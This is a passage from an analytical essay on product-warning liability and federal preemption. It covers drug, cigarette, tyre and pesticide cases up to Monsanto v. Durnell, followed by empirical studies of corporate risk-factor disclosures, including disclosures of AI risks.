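In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a verdict against a manufacturer of generic sulindac. New Hampshire law allowed the manufacturer to meet its duty by making the drug safer or strengthening the warning, but the firm could do neither. Sulindac has a single active molecule, which a generic maker has to copy, and *Mensing* had already established that the firm could not change the label. The First Circuit had upheld the verdict because the firm could stop selling sulindac in New Hampshire. Alito, writing for five justices, rejected that reasoning and held that a firm trying to obey both state and federal law does not have to leave the market.

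A patient's right to damages can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or generic version, and generics fill about nine in ten US prescriptions. Wolfman and Feldman (2011), in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, predicted that the first ruling would immunise generic makers against failure-to-warn claims. Some patients have instead sued the brand-name firm that wrote the label. Most courts reject these claims because the patient did not take that firm's product, though California allowed one in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their own warnings, which would have undercut *Mensing*, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

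Brand-name makers have some protection against design claims too. In *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015), the Sixth Circuit held that federal law preempted a design claim over a contraceptive patch because the maker would have needed the FDA's permission to change the dose. Where courts follow that ruling, an injured patient's main remaining claim is that the warning was inadequate.

### When the regulator has refused a warning

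*Levine* left open what counts as clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a warning. Merck raised that question in litigation over Fosamax, its osteoporosis drug. More than 500 patients alleged that between 1999 and 2010 the drug caused atypical femoral fractures, in which the thigh bone breaks with little or no force. The original 1995 label did not mention such fractures, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019).

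In 2008 Merck asked the FDA for permission to add the fractures to the label's list of adverse reactions and a longer warning about "stress fractures" to the Precautions section. The agency accepted the first change and refused the second. Merck argued that the refusal proved it could not have warned patients. The patients replied that the FDA had objected only to the term "stress fractures", which usually means small cracks from repeated strain. In January 2011 Merck added a warning to the Precautions section in nearly the exact words the FDA had proposed, as the New Jersey Law Journal's *Here We Go Again* (2024) recounts.

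In a unanimous 2019 ruling, the Supreme Court set out what a drug maker has to show, but did not decide who was right. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, the firm must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law requires, and that the FDA told the firm it would not approve that warning. The Court also assigned the question to judges instead of juries, which SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2019) called a strategic win for manufacturers.

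A trial judge ruled in 2022 that Merck had met the test, but the Third Circuit reversed in 2024. The court could not tell from the FDA's letter whether the agency had doubted the science or only objected to the wording, and it held that courts should resolve such close cases against preemption, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in June 2025, leaving Merck without its earlier victory in 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

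Six weeks later the two sides signed a settlement. Organon, the former Merck division that now sells Fosamax, told investors that the amount was confidential but not material to its finances, and that the deal called for at least 95% of eligible clients to release their claims. Patients had until the end of 2025 to join. Tavrn, a legal software vendor, cites an official count of 550 federal cases still pending in July 2026, though some of these may be settled cases awaiting dismissal.

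The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Case Management Order* (2025) required patients who stayed out of the settlement and broke a bone after the 2011 label change to explain how Merck's conduct could have caused the fracture. The improved label thus made claims over later injuries harder to prove, though it did not protect Merck against claims over earlier ones.

Merck was more successful with Gardasil, its vaccine against the human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. Many plaintiffs alleged that the vaccine gave them postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a disorder in which the heart races when a person stands up. In March 2025 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled that federal law preempted 16 test cases. He found that Merck could not have added a warning without the FDA's prior approval because there was too little new evidence linking the vaccine to the alleged injuries. A manufacturer's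 ability to add a warning before the FDA approves it, which defeated Wyeth's defense in *Levine*, therefore depends on the strength of the evidence.

The Gardasil patients appealed, but in October 2025 their lawyers agreed to a proposed settlement. The settlement was final by the time Merck (2026) published its second-quarter results, in which the company described the total payment as considerably less than the expected cost of defending the cases. Claims Journal's *Merck to Settle Bulk of Gardasil Suits for About $50 Million* (2026) reported the amount.

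### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went further than any other state by treating FDA approval as an almost complete liability shield. Under a 1995 law, a drug was not defective if the FDA had approved it and the manufacturer sold it with the approved label. A patient could overcome this immunity by showing that the manufacturer had bribed an official, or had deliberately withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that federal law preempted the second exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud, which left the exception of little use to patients.

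The immunity even blocked a suit against Merck by the state's attorney general, who sought to recover public money spent on Vioxx. Merck had withdrawn the painkiller in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A Michigan appeals court dismissed the suit in 2011. The legislature later repealed the immunity, effective February 2024. Approval can still support a presumption that the maker is not liable, but a patient can now rebut that presumption with evidence.

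Michigan's law had a clear legal effect, but its effect on drug makers' behaviour is hard to measure because they sell the same products with the same labels in every state. A firm that Michigan patients could not sue still had to worry about lawsuits from patients in Ohio.

### The over-warning argument

Drug makers argue that the threat of lawsuits leads them to put too many warnings on labels. Long lists can bury the most serious danger, as Judge Wilkinson reasoned about saw manuals, and warnings about speculative dangers may deter patients from taking a drug they need. The FDA has expressed both concerns. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2025), a pro-business group that supported Merck in the Fosamax case, objected that Congress did not intend a jury of twelve laypeople to rewrite a label in hindsight.

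A truthful warning could do harm. For example, a hypothetical bone drug prevents 100 hip fractures and causes five thigh fractures among 10,000 patients. A stronger warning would help doctors prevent three of the five thigh fractures by noticing early symptoms. But if the warning also frightens 5% of patients into stopping treatment, about five more of them will break a hip. If all fractures count equally, the warning does more harm than good once it leads more than about 3% of patients to stop. When a patient with a broken thigh sues, the jury doesn't hear from patients who avoided the drug and broke a hip.

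Stevens's main reply in *Levine* was that federal law makes the manufacturer, not the FDA, responsible for keeping the label adequate. The firm has better information about its drug and can add a warning without waiting for approval. Neither Wyeth nor the US government could name a case in which the FDA had acted against a firm for strengthening a warning in this way. Waiting for the agency can also be dangerous, because trials often miss rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one case.

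The over-warning argument is also weaker when the missing text is an instruction rather than another item on a list of warnings. Levine's lawyers wanted clinicians to use a drip, so patients could still have received the drug. The argument is stronger for a disputed side effect, such as those in the Gardasil cases, where a warning might have reduced vaccination without preventing any injuries. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority in *Levine*, suggested that the FDA could issue specific regulations identifying the labels for which its requirements should be a ceiling as well as a floor.

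### Approval before sale

Before a drug maker can rely on a label, it has to persuade the FDA to let it sell the drug. A 1938 law required firms to submit their safety studies and proposed labels, though a firm could start selling after 60 days if the agency did not act. In 1962, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Levine*, Congress put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which now has to show that the drug is safe and effective for the uses on the label. This normally takes long and costly clinical trials. So before a doctor reads the warnings, the FDA has examined the evidence and decided that the drug's benefits justify the remaining risks.

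The main limit on comparing drug labels with AI system cards is that no US law requires a regulator to approve an AI model before its release. The developer typically chooses most of the tests, writes the system card and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many people also use AI models without a professional to weigh the risks for them, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug. A rule that gave system cards the legal effect of drug labels would therefore protect a developer's own judgement about its product, whereas in *Levine* even the FDA's approval did not defeat the claim.

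## Consumer product law: cigarettes, tyres and pesticides

A drug maker drafts its own label and submits it to the FDA, but Congress wrote the warning for cigarettes and, in the same laws, limited what states could require of cigarette makers. Smokers who later sued over inadequate warnings therefore faced the difficulty that every pack had carried the official one.

### The cigarette warnings

In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a serious enough hazard to warrant "remedial action". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, responded with a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also moved to regulate cigarette labels and advertising.

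Congress asked the FTC to wait and passed a milder law in July 1965. Each pack had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". No state or federal agency could require a different health statement on the pack, or any health statement at all in advertisements. Congress declared that the law was meant to inform the public and to protect the national economy from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

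The advertising provisions were due to expire in 1969. As the date approached, the FTC revived its proposal, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertisements in print and on the air. Congress then passed a second law, which banned cigarette commercials on radio and television and required packs to state that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking "is dangerous to your health". The law also rewrote the preemption clause on advertising so that states could impose no "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

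### Rose Cipollone's claims

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942, at 16. Her first brand was Chesterfield, which Liggett made and described as "mild". According to Fenswick in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, she took this to mean safe, though she worried about her health from the beginning and changed brands several times. In 1983 she sued Liggett and two other makers. She died of lung cancer the next year, and first her husband and then her son continued the case.

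Cigarette makers had faced lawsuits since the 1950s, but *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* was apparently the first in which they argued that the federal warning laws protected them. In 1992, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1965 Act did not, because it restricted only the rules that legislatures and agencies could make. The 1969 wording was broader. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that a damages award enforces a legal duty and can therefore impose a "requirement" just as a regulation can. For each claim, he asked whether the underlying duty was based on smoking and health and concerned advertising or promotion. Three justices would have allowed all the claims and two would have blocked them all, so Stevens's group decided each outcome.

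| What the smoker alleges about the maker's conduct after 1969 | Did the 1969 Act block the claim? |
|---|---|
| Its advertising needed more or clearer health warnings | Yes |
| Its advertising played down the official warning | Yes |
| It broke an express promise about its cigarettes | No |
| It lied about an important fact | No |
| It hid facts that state law required it to disclose by some means other than advertising | No |
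| It conspired with other makers to deceive the public | No |

The makers also conceded that the Act did not generally excuse them from adopting a demonstrably safer design. But a claim that survived preemption could still fail under state law, and the trial court had already rejected Cipollone's design claims on other grounds.

Cigarette makers also had a defense that did not depend on preemption, which was that smokers knew about the danger and chose to smoke anyway. In Cipollone's case, the jury found that Liggett should have warned her before 1966 and had broken promises about its cigarettes, but also that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger. It put 80% of the responsibility on her, so her estate recovered nothing. Her husband won $400,000 for his own losses from the broken promises, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues.

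Cipollone had smoked for more than 23 years before packs carried any warning. If someone who started later sued, cigarette makers could use the label as evidence that the smoker knew the risks. The trial judge initially rejected the preemption defense, but predicted that a smoker would find it "extremely difficult" to prove the federal warning inadequate.

Cigarette makers later tried to extend their protection to claims of deceptive advertising. Smokers in Maine alleged that Philip Morris had sold Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights as lower in tar and nicotine while knowing that people inhaled as much from them as from regular cigarettes. Standard tests recorded lower amounts, but smokers covered the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, took larger puffs and held the smoke in for longer. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit proceed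 by five votes to four. Stevens held that Maine's ban on deceptive trade practices was not a rule "based on" smoking or health because it mentions neither.

*Altria* limited the shield to complaints that amount to a demand for more warnings. The smokers had given up any claim for personal injury, and the justices did not decide whether the advertisements had deceived anyone. Stevens added that the official warnings might still help the makers show that the word "light" was not material to buyers. Judge Becker had reasoned similarly about the Taj Mahal bonds.

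### When a maker could have changed the design

Makers of most other products had no such statute, but many could rely on comment j of the Second Restatement, which lets a seller assume that users will heed its warnings, even if the seller could have cheaply made the product safer. The comment helped Ryobi defeat Wilson Hood's claim over his saw.

The Third Restatement rejects that approach. Under its comment l, a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", because it may not reach users, or they may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow it. In the accompanying example, a worker loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, and the compactor severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but he can still bring a design claim because a warning cannot stop someone from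 slipping and a guard might have protected him. If no safer design is reasonable, however, an adequate warning is normally enough to protect the manufacturer from liability.

The Third Restatement called comment j "unfortunate language". It cited critics including Howard Latin, who had applied cognitive psychology to product warnings in a 1994 article. People encounter far more warnings than they can read, remember and act on, so even a well-written warning will fail to protect some users who are tired, distracted or mistaken about what they are doing. Latin concluded that a warning should supplement a reasonably safe design and never replace it. He also doubted that courts could reliably judge how well a warning works.

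Scholars disagreed about whether consumers tend to underestimate or overestimate product risks. Hanson and Kysar (1999) placed Latin in the first camp and others, such as W. Kip Viscusi, in the second. Latin's argument does not depend on which camp is right, because a mechanic who overestimates the risk of a tyre exploding can still misjudge the size of a wheel.

Limited attention also underlies the over-warning argument that drug makers and Judge Wilkinson used against longer labels. The defense-side blogger Bexis points out that the Third Restatement accepts this argument too. But if users cannot absorb a longer label, the case for making the product itself safer is stronger.

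### The exploding tyre

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. The bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim, cannot settle properly on a rim half an inch too large, and it may snap as the pressure rises. A red and yellow label on the tyre showed a worker flying through the air and warned users never to combine those two sizes or lean over the tyre while inflating it, and to use a safety cage or another restraint.

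Martinez ignored all of this. He had just removed a 16-inch tyre from the same rim and assumed that the rim was 16 inches too. There was no evidence that his workshop had a safety cage.

Martinez's family argued that the manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, should have used a stronger bead made from a single strand of wire, without the splice at which the older type tended to break. They did not criticise the label. Goodrich's own expert testified that in a mismatched tyre the older bead could fail at 60 pounds per square inch, while the single-strand bead would hold to at least 130. Firestone had described the weakness in a 1955 patent application. Goodyear had used single-strand beads in some truck tyres since 1977, and Goodrich adopted them for some of its own in 1991, a year after it made Martinez's tyre. In 1976, one of Goodrich's predecessor companies had tested a mismatched tyre with the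 stated aim of gathering evidence "for use in lawsuits involving broken beads", and the tyre exploded.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a jury's finding that the tyre was defective. The jury had assessed the family's actual damages at $5.5 million. The majority refused to adopt comment j and held that a jury should weigh the warning along with the risk, the cost of a safer design and that design's effect on the product's usefulness. The facts differed from Hood's case in that Goodrich had never fitted the safer part, while Hood had removed a guard that Ryobi supplied.

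The four dissenters would have ruled that the warning made the tyre reasonably safe. They had some evidence that the label worked, since few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it. Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tyres, and the company said 33 of them involved tyres without the picture on the label. The majority accepted that such evidence might persuade many juries. But the number of lawsuits cannot establish how well the picture worked unless we also know how many tyres of each kind were in use.

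Goodrich also argued that a stronger bead would only postpone the danger, because a mismatched tyre that survived inflation would later blow out on the road. Its witnesses could not name anyone this had happened to. One of them, an engineer, agreed with the family's lawyer that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but always encounter the design.

### Pesticide labels before *Durnell*

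Pesticide makers have a stronger defense than Goodrich did, because a federal agency approves their warnings. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the EPA must find that a pesticide's label contains every warning necessary to protect health before registering the pesticide for sale. A pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning is "misbranded" and illegal to sell. The Act's "Uniformity" clause bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from those required under" the Act, though they can still ban a pesticide.

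The Supreme Court first interpreted this clause in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Farmers alleged that Dow had failed to warn them that its pesticide would stunt crops in a particular type of soil. The justices held that a state may enforce a duty equivalent to the federal ban on misbranding, because such a duty adds nothing to federal law. They sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the farmers' claim rested on such a duty.

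After *Bates*, most courts that considered the question let users of the weedkiller Roundup sue over its lack of a cancer warning. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, then Roundup's active ingredient, as a probable carcinogen. The EPA has repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. By July 2026 Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). About 69,000 more suits were pending.

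### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The Supreme Court agreed to hear John Durnell's case because one federal appeals court had sided with Monsanto while others had not. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, argued that the justices should not let "a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment," meaning the EPA's (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed killer*, 2026). But about a dozen juries had found that Roundup caused a plaintiff's cancer.

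On June 25, 2026, seven justices ruled for Monsanto. Both sides accepted that a duty to warn under state tort law counts as a state labelling requirement, so the dispute was about what federal law required. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA-approved label is itself a federal requirement, because the manufacturer must use it until the agency approves or orders a change. Durnell's claim would have required adding a cancer warning to that label, so the uniformity clause blocked it. Kavanaugh relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court had interpreted a nearly identical clause the same way for FDA-approved medical devices.

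Durnell objected that evidence of danger may emerge after the EPA has approved a label. Kavanaugh answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm or face penalties, that the EPA reviews each registration every 15 years, and that anyone can petition the agency and challenge a refusal in court. These procedures could improve the label, but none compensates a person who is already ill.

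Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the relevant federal requirement was the ban on misbranding, and that Missouri's duty to warn matched it. She cited a provision under which registration is evidence that a label complies with the law but is never a defence to an offence under the Act, so an approved label can still be illegal. In 1999, for example, the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not mention that the product could leak. It then found the product misbranded because it could leak or spray onto the user, and penalised Monsanto in 2000.

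Kavanaugh replied that this provision concerns only the EPA's own enforcement. He also relied on a government lawyer's assurance that the agency does not penalise companies for keeping an approved label. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the leak case.

The two justices also disagreed about *Bates*. Kavanaugh confined it to complaints about whether a pesticide works, which the EPA had not reviewed, though it had reviewed safety. This distinction can explain why the Court sent the farmers' case back, but not why it also told a lower court in 2005 to reconsider, in light of *Bates*, a ruling that FIFRA blocked a safety claim against Monsanto. Such an order does not decide who should win, but it is some evidence that *Bates* originally had a wider meaning. Kavanaugh's interpretation better serves uniformity, because under Jackson's, juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions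 about the same label.

Jackson added that Monsanto could have warned users without waiting for approval. The EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states in this way at least six times. Wyeth's preemption defense against Diana Levine failed because drug law gave the company a similar freedom to strengthen its label. Kavanaugh denied that Monsanto could add a warning without approval, but held that it would not matter if Monsanto could. The EPA still did not require a cancer warning, so a state that demanded one would be adding to federal law.

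Monsanto was therefore protected by an approved label that lacked a cancer warning, whereas cigarette makers had to print a warning to gain their protection. If the EPA is right about glyphosate, there was no cancer risk to disclose, but if it is wrong, users who were harmed cannot recover damages for the missing warning, even after the agency corrects the label.

### How far the ruling reaches

Pesticide makers gain the most. Aidala, Burchi and Hansen (2026) call *Durnell* the Court's most significant interpretation of the uniformity clause since *Bates*. The law professor Michael Herz, writing in The Regulatory Review, expects the ruling to end California's power to require its own cancer warnings on registered pesticides. The decision also strengthened Monsanto's position in settlement talks. By July, a judge had given preliminary approval to a proposed $7.25 billion class settlement.

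The ruling does not end every Roundup case, because many plaintiffs also rely on other legal theories. The uniformity clause covers only labelling and packaging, so it gives Monsanto little protection against a claim that it should have sold a safer product. Hjelmaas notes that Monsanto has phased out glyphosate in household Roundup and now offers several formulas without it. Plaintiffs might use these formulas as evidence that a safer design was feasible, but they would still have to prove that glyphosate caused their cancer.

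Lawyers disagree about the ruling's effect on other products. Kavanaugh observed that several federal statutes contain similar clauses. The law firm Dechert (2026) says these statutes apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics, nutrition labels, and meat and poultry, among others, and expects the ruling to help block or narrow claims in those industries. Herz thinks the ruling's effect is limited to pesticide labels, because it depended on one provision of one statute.

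Dechert's list overstates the likely effect on injury claims. Congress expressly preserved state product liability law in the provisions on over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, so people injured by those products should still be able to sue over missing warnings. The ruling applies more readily to meat and poultry, because the Department of Agriculture reviews some of those labels before sale and the statutes contain no equally broad exception.

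*Durnell* can protect a manufacturer only where a federal agency has decided what the safety label must contain, the manufacturer has to use that label, and Congress has barred states from requiring more. Most household goods are sold without any agency approving their warnings. A company that writes its own warning therefore cannot use *Durnell* as a defense, however candid the warning is, and can still face the kind of design claim that Martinez won.

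## Studies of court rulings, filings and labels

Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu studied more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015, each ruling on a company's request to dismiss a lawsuit over allegedly misleading forecasts. They wanted to know whether a longer list of risks in an annual report helps a company in court, which a few well-known cases cannot show. Their study, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, measures the legal effect of disclosure unusually directly because they recorded what each judge wrote about the warning itself.

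### What judges accepted

In 409 of the opinions, the judge decided whether the company's warnings were good enough for the PSLRA's safe harbor. The company won on that point in 264 of them, or about 65%. After adjusting for the company's size, industry and other features, the odds of dismissal were about seven times higher when the judge found the warnings good enough.

Judges who accepted a warning most often wrote simply that it did what the statute requires (94 times). They also called it specific or tailored (57 times), gave no clear explanation (47 times), or pointed to its length (30 times). One judge, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that the company's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Judges who rejected a warning most often said that the company had left out a material risk (51 times). They also cited vague wording (35 times) or found that the supposed risk was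 already happening (20 times).

These reasons give companies some grounds for writing long, loose lists. A longer list is less likely to omit something, and a vaguer warning covers more of the things that might go wrong. To test whether such lists do better, the researchers examined 144 lawsuits filed after the SEC had begun requiring a separate risk-factor section in annual reports. They measured three features of each section:

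- **Length** is the number of words, compared with the section of the company whose business was most similar.
- **Specificity** is the number of names, dates, amounts and percentages per word, again compared with that similar company. Alder Tools, the hypothetical saw maker, would score higher if it named its biggest retailer instead of calling it "one retailer".
- **Standardization** is the share of words that fall in sentences full of stock phrases. Software split each sentence into overlapping three-word phrases and checked how many were common in the company's industry. In general, a sentence counted as standardized if at least a tenth of its phrases were common. About 55% of the words in the average section fell in such sentences.

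The researchers ran a parallel test on the SEC, whose staff review annual reports and send letters asking companies to fix deficiencies. The test covered 33,725 reports, about 5% of which drew a letter about risk factors. For each feature, the table shows the estimated effect of moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Change in the risk-factor section | Chance that a judge finds it inadequate | Chance of an SEC letter about it |
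|---|---|---|
| Longer | Down 7.6 percentage points | No clear change |
| Less specific | Down 13.7 points | No clear change |
| More standardized | No clear change | Down 0.5 points |

Half a point is about a tenth of the average company's chance of getting a letter. Wording common within an industry helped, but phrases common across the whole market made no difference, perhaps because SEC staff specialise by industry and learn what companies in that industry normally write. The staff also push companies towards longer lists of risk factors. In a sample of 200 letters, they asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one seven times.

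The link between specificity and court rulings is firmer than the link between length and rulings, which became statistically weak once the researchers controlled for the topics each company covered. Both results rest on a small sample of 246 annual reports. Some of these reports came from the same lawsuit and shared a single ruling, and the model had dozens of control variables.

The specificity result also does not prove that judges ignore their own demand for tailored warnings. The result came mainly from the number of proper names, and a warning can be tailored without naming anyone. Alder's warning that a retailer buying a third of its saws might leave in June closely describes Alder's situation, but the software would find few names in it.

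These figures come from a 2018 draft. Cazier and colleagues reported the same general pattern in the version published in *The Accounting Review* in 2021. They also found that after a judge accepted a company's wording, others in its industry borrowed that wording more often. Rulings on risk factors also led those companies to lengthen their own lists.

### Lawsuits that nobody filed

Every company in the court sample had already been sued, so the study cannot show whether long lists deter lawsuits, and such deterrence could distort its results. Suppose shareholders consider 20 suits against companies with short lists and 20 against companies with long ones, and the warnings would hold up in half of each group. If the long lists deter eight of the ten suits that the companies would have won, 12 go ahead and the companies win two of them, or 17%. The companies with short lists win ten of 20,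 or 50%. Long lists would then look worse in court even though they had prevented eight lawsuits.

Other biases could exaggerate the benefit. A company that writes long risk factors may also hire better lawyers, who would have won more often anyway. Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations. The sample also omits cases in which the judge did not decide whether the warning was adequate.

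### What investors learn

Long, vague warnings also have drawbacks. In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences with risk-related words in annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When a company's count rose, its share price became more volatile and investors traded its shares more. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell and colleagues (2014) examined risk-factor sections from 2005 to 2008. Companies with longer sections later had more volatile shares that moved more with the overall market, and investors demanded a higher return for holding them.

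This suggests that risk factors inform investors, since empty phrases should not change how they value a company. But when a company's business becomes riskier, it will probably write more about its risks and its share price will probably swing more, even if nobody reads the filing. Word counts are also a coarse measure, as Duke University's *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022) points out.

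Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) avoided some of these problems in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, which introduced the measure of specificity that Cazier and colleagues later used. Share prices reacted more strongly to specific sections, and analysts were better able to assess the company's underlying risk. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, studied the updates that some companies make in quarterly reports. Companies that updated their risk factors had lower share returns afterwards than companies that did not, so investors had apparently reacted too little at first. This happened mainly when an important update was vague about how the risk would affect the business. Vague wording can therefore help a company in court while slowing its investors' understanding of the risk.

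The threat of a lawsuit can also improve warnings. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, estimated how likely companies were to face a securities fraud suit, then followed 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies from 1996 to 2010. The median high-risk company's list of risk factors grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The median low-risk company's list never passed 600 words until 2005, when the SEC made the lists compulsory and it grew sharply.

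High-risk companies also rewrote more of their lists each year. Nelson and Pritchard compared each list with the previous year's by dividing the number of three-word phrases that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, so an exact copy scores 1. The median was 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, which means both groups reused most of their text. Lists from two different companies typically scored about 0.02. Companies added to their lists when their risk of being sued rose, but did not shorten them when it fell.

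While disclosure was voluntary, longer lists predicted greater share price volatility in the following year only at high-risk companies. This difference disappeared after 2005, so the SEC's rule seems to have made companies that had little reason to fear a lawsuit take disclosure more seriously. This is compatible with the findings of Cazier and colleagues, because the threat of a lawsuit can push companies to write longer, more current lists even if courts still reward loose wording.

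Later evidence suggests that risk disclosures have become less informative. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang found that investors reacted less to unexpected risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues describe a similar change for cybersecurity warnings in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). At first, companies that disclosed the risk were more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to give the warning regardless of their exposure, which made it less useful to investors trying to tell which companies were in danger.

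Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard examined the Covid-19 risk factors that 3,000 companies disclosed from 2020 to 2023. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, they found that companies widely copied the earliest disclosures, a pattern the researchers call "follow the leader".

Copying language from earlier prospectuses may be expensive for a company selling shares for the first time. McClane (2019), in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, measured how much of each prospectus repeated earlier ones. Companies with more repeated text tended to sell their shares further below the price they reached on the first day of trading. A company that sells ten million shares at $20 gives up $30 million if they close at $23 that day. Investors may demand a discount when a prospectus contains little useful information, but another possible explanation is that companies that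 are hard to describe rely more on stock phrases.

### AI risks in ordinary companies' filings

Companies have quickly added AI to the risk factors in their filings. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) gives the 2024 figure as 58%. A separate review by Deloitte and the University of Southern California put the 2024 share at over 60%, according to *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

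Smaller companies mention AI less often. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covered US public companies more broadly and found that the share mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks. Many disclosures were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

The Autonomy Institute, a think tank, found that 380 companies in the S&P 500 added or expanded descriptions of AI risks in 2025. Two in five companies disclosed cyber threats from AI, and at least 100 mentioned bias, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*.

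Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 British annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, about one in ten of those that mentioned the risk, contained a disclosure he classed as substantive. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm. The exact proportions are uncertain because the models' labels matched those of human readers only moderately well.

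Allmendinger and colleagues compared SEC filings with AI incidents to test whether companies' warnings, even if generic, cover the dangers that matter. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm, mostly from news reports, and sorted them into 24 types of risk. In 1,901 of these incidents, a company that supplied or used the system had filed reports with the SEC both before and after. In half of those 1,901, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next regular report.

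Whether companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on the kind of harm. Their filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and the filings did not mention that type of risk before or after.

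Chance does not explain the difference. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year, the filings covered 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the real data. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a danger when someone can make them pay for it. People can often sue a company that violates their privacy, but hardly anyone has a legal claim over a decline in the quality of public information. The researchers could not observe what each incident cost the company, however, so some of the omitted incidents may have been expensive.

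The share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop may come from broader wording, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Such a sentence could help the company in court if judges treat it as they treated the vague warnings in Cazier's sample, but it would give investors very little information.

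Companies seldom revised a warning to reflect an incident. For 845 incidents, company reports disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of these cases the next report repeated the passage unchanged, and in another 44% the company edited it without adding anything about that type of risk. Only 23 revisions mentioned the technology, product or harm involved, and companies reported the incident itself ten times. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, likewise found specific disclosure for 1.3% of incidents.

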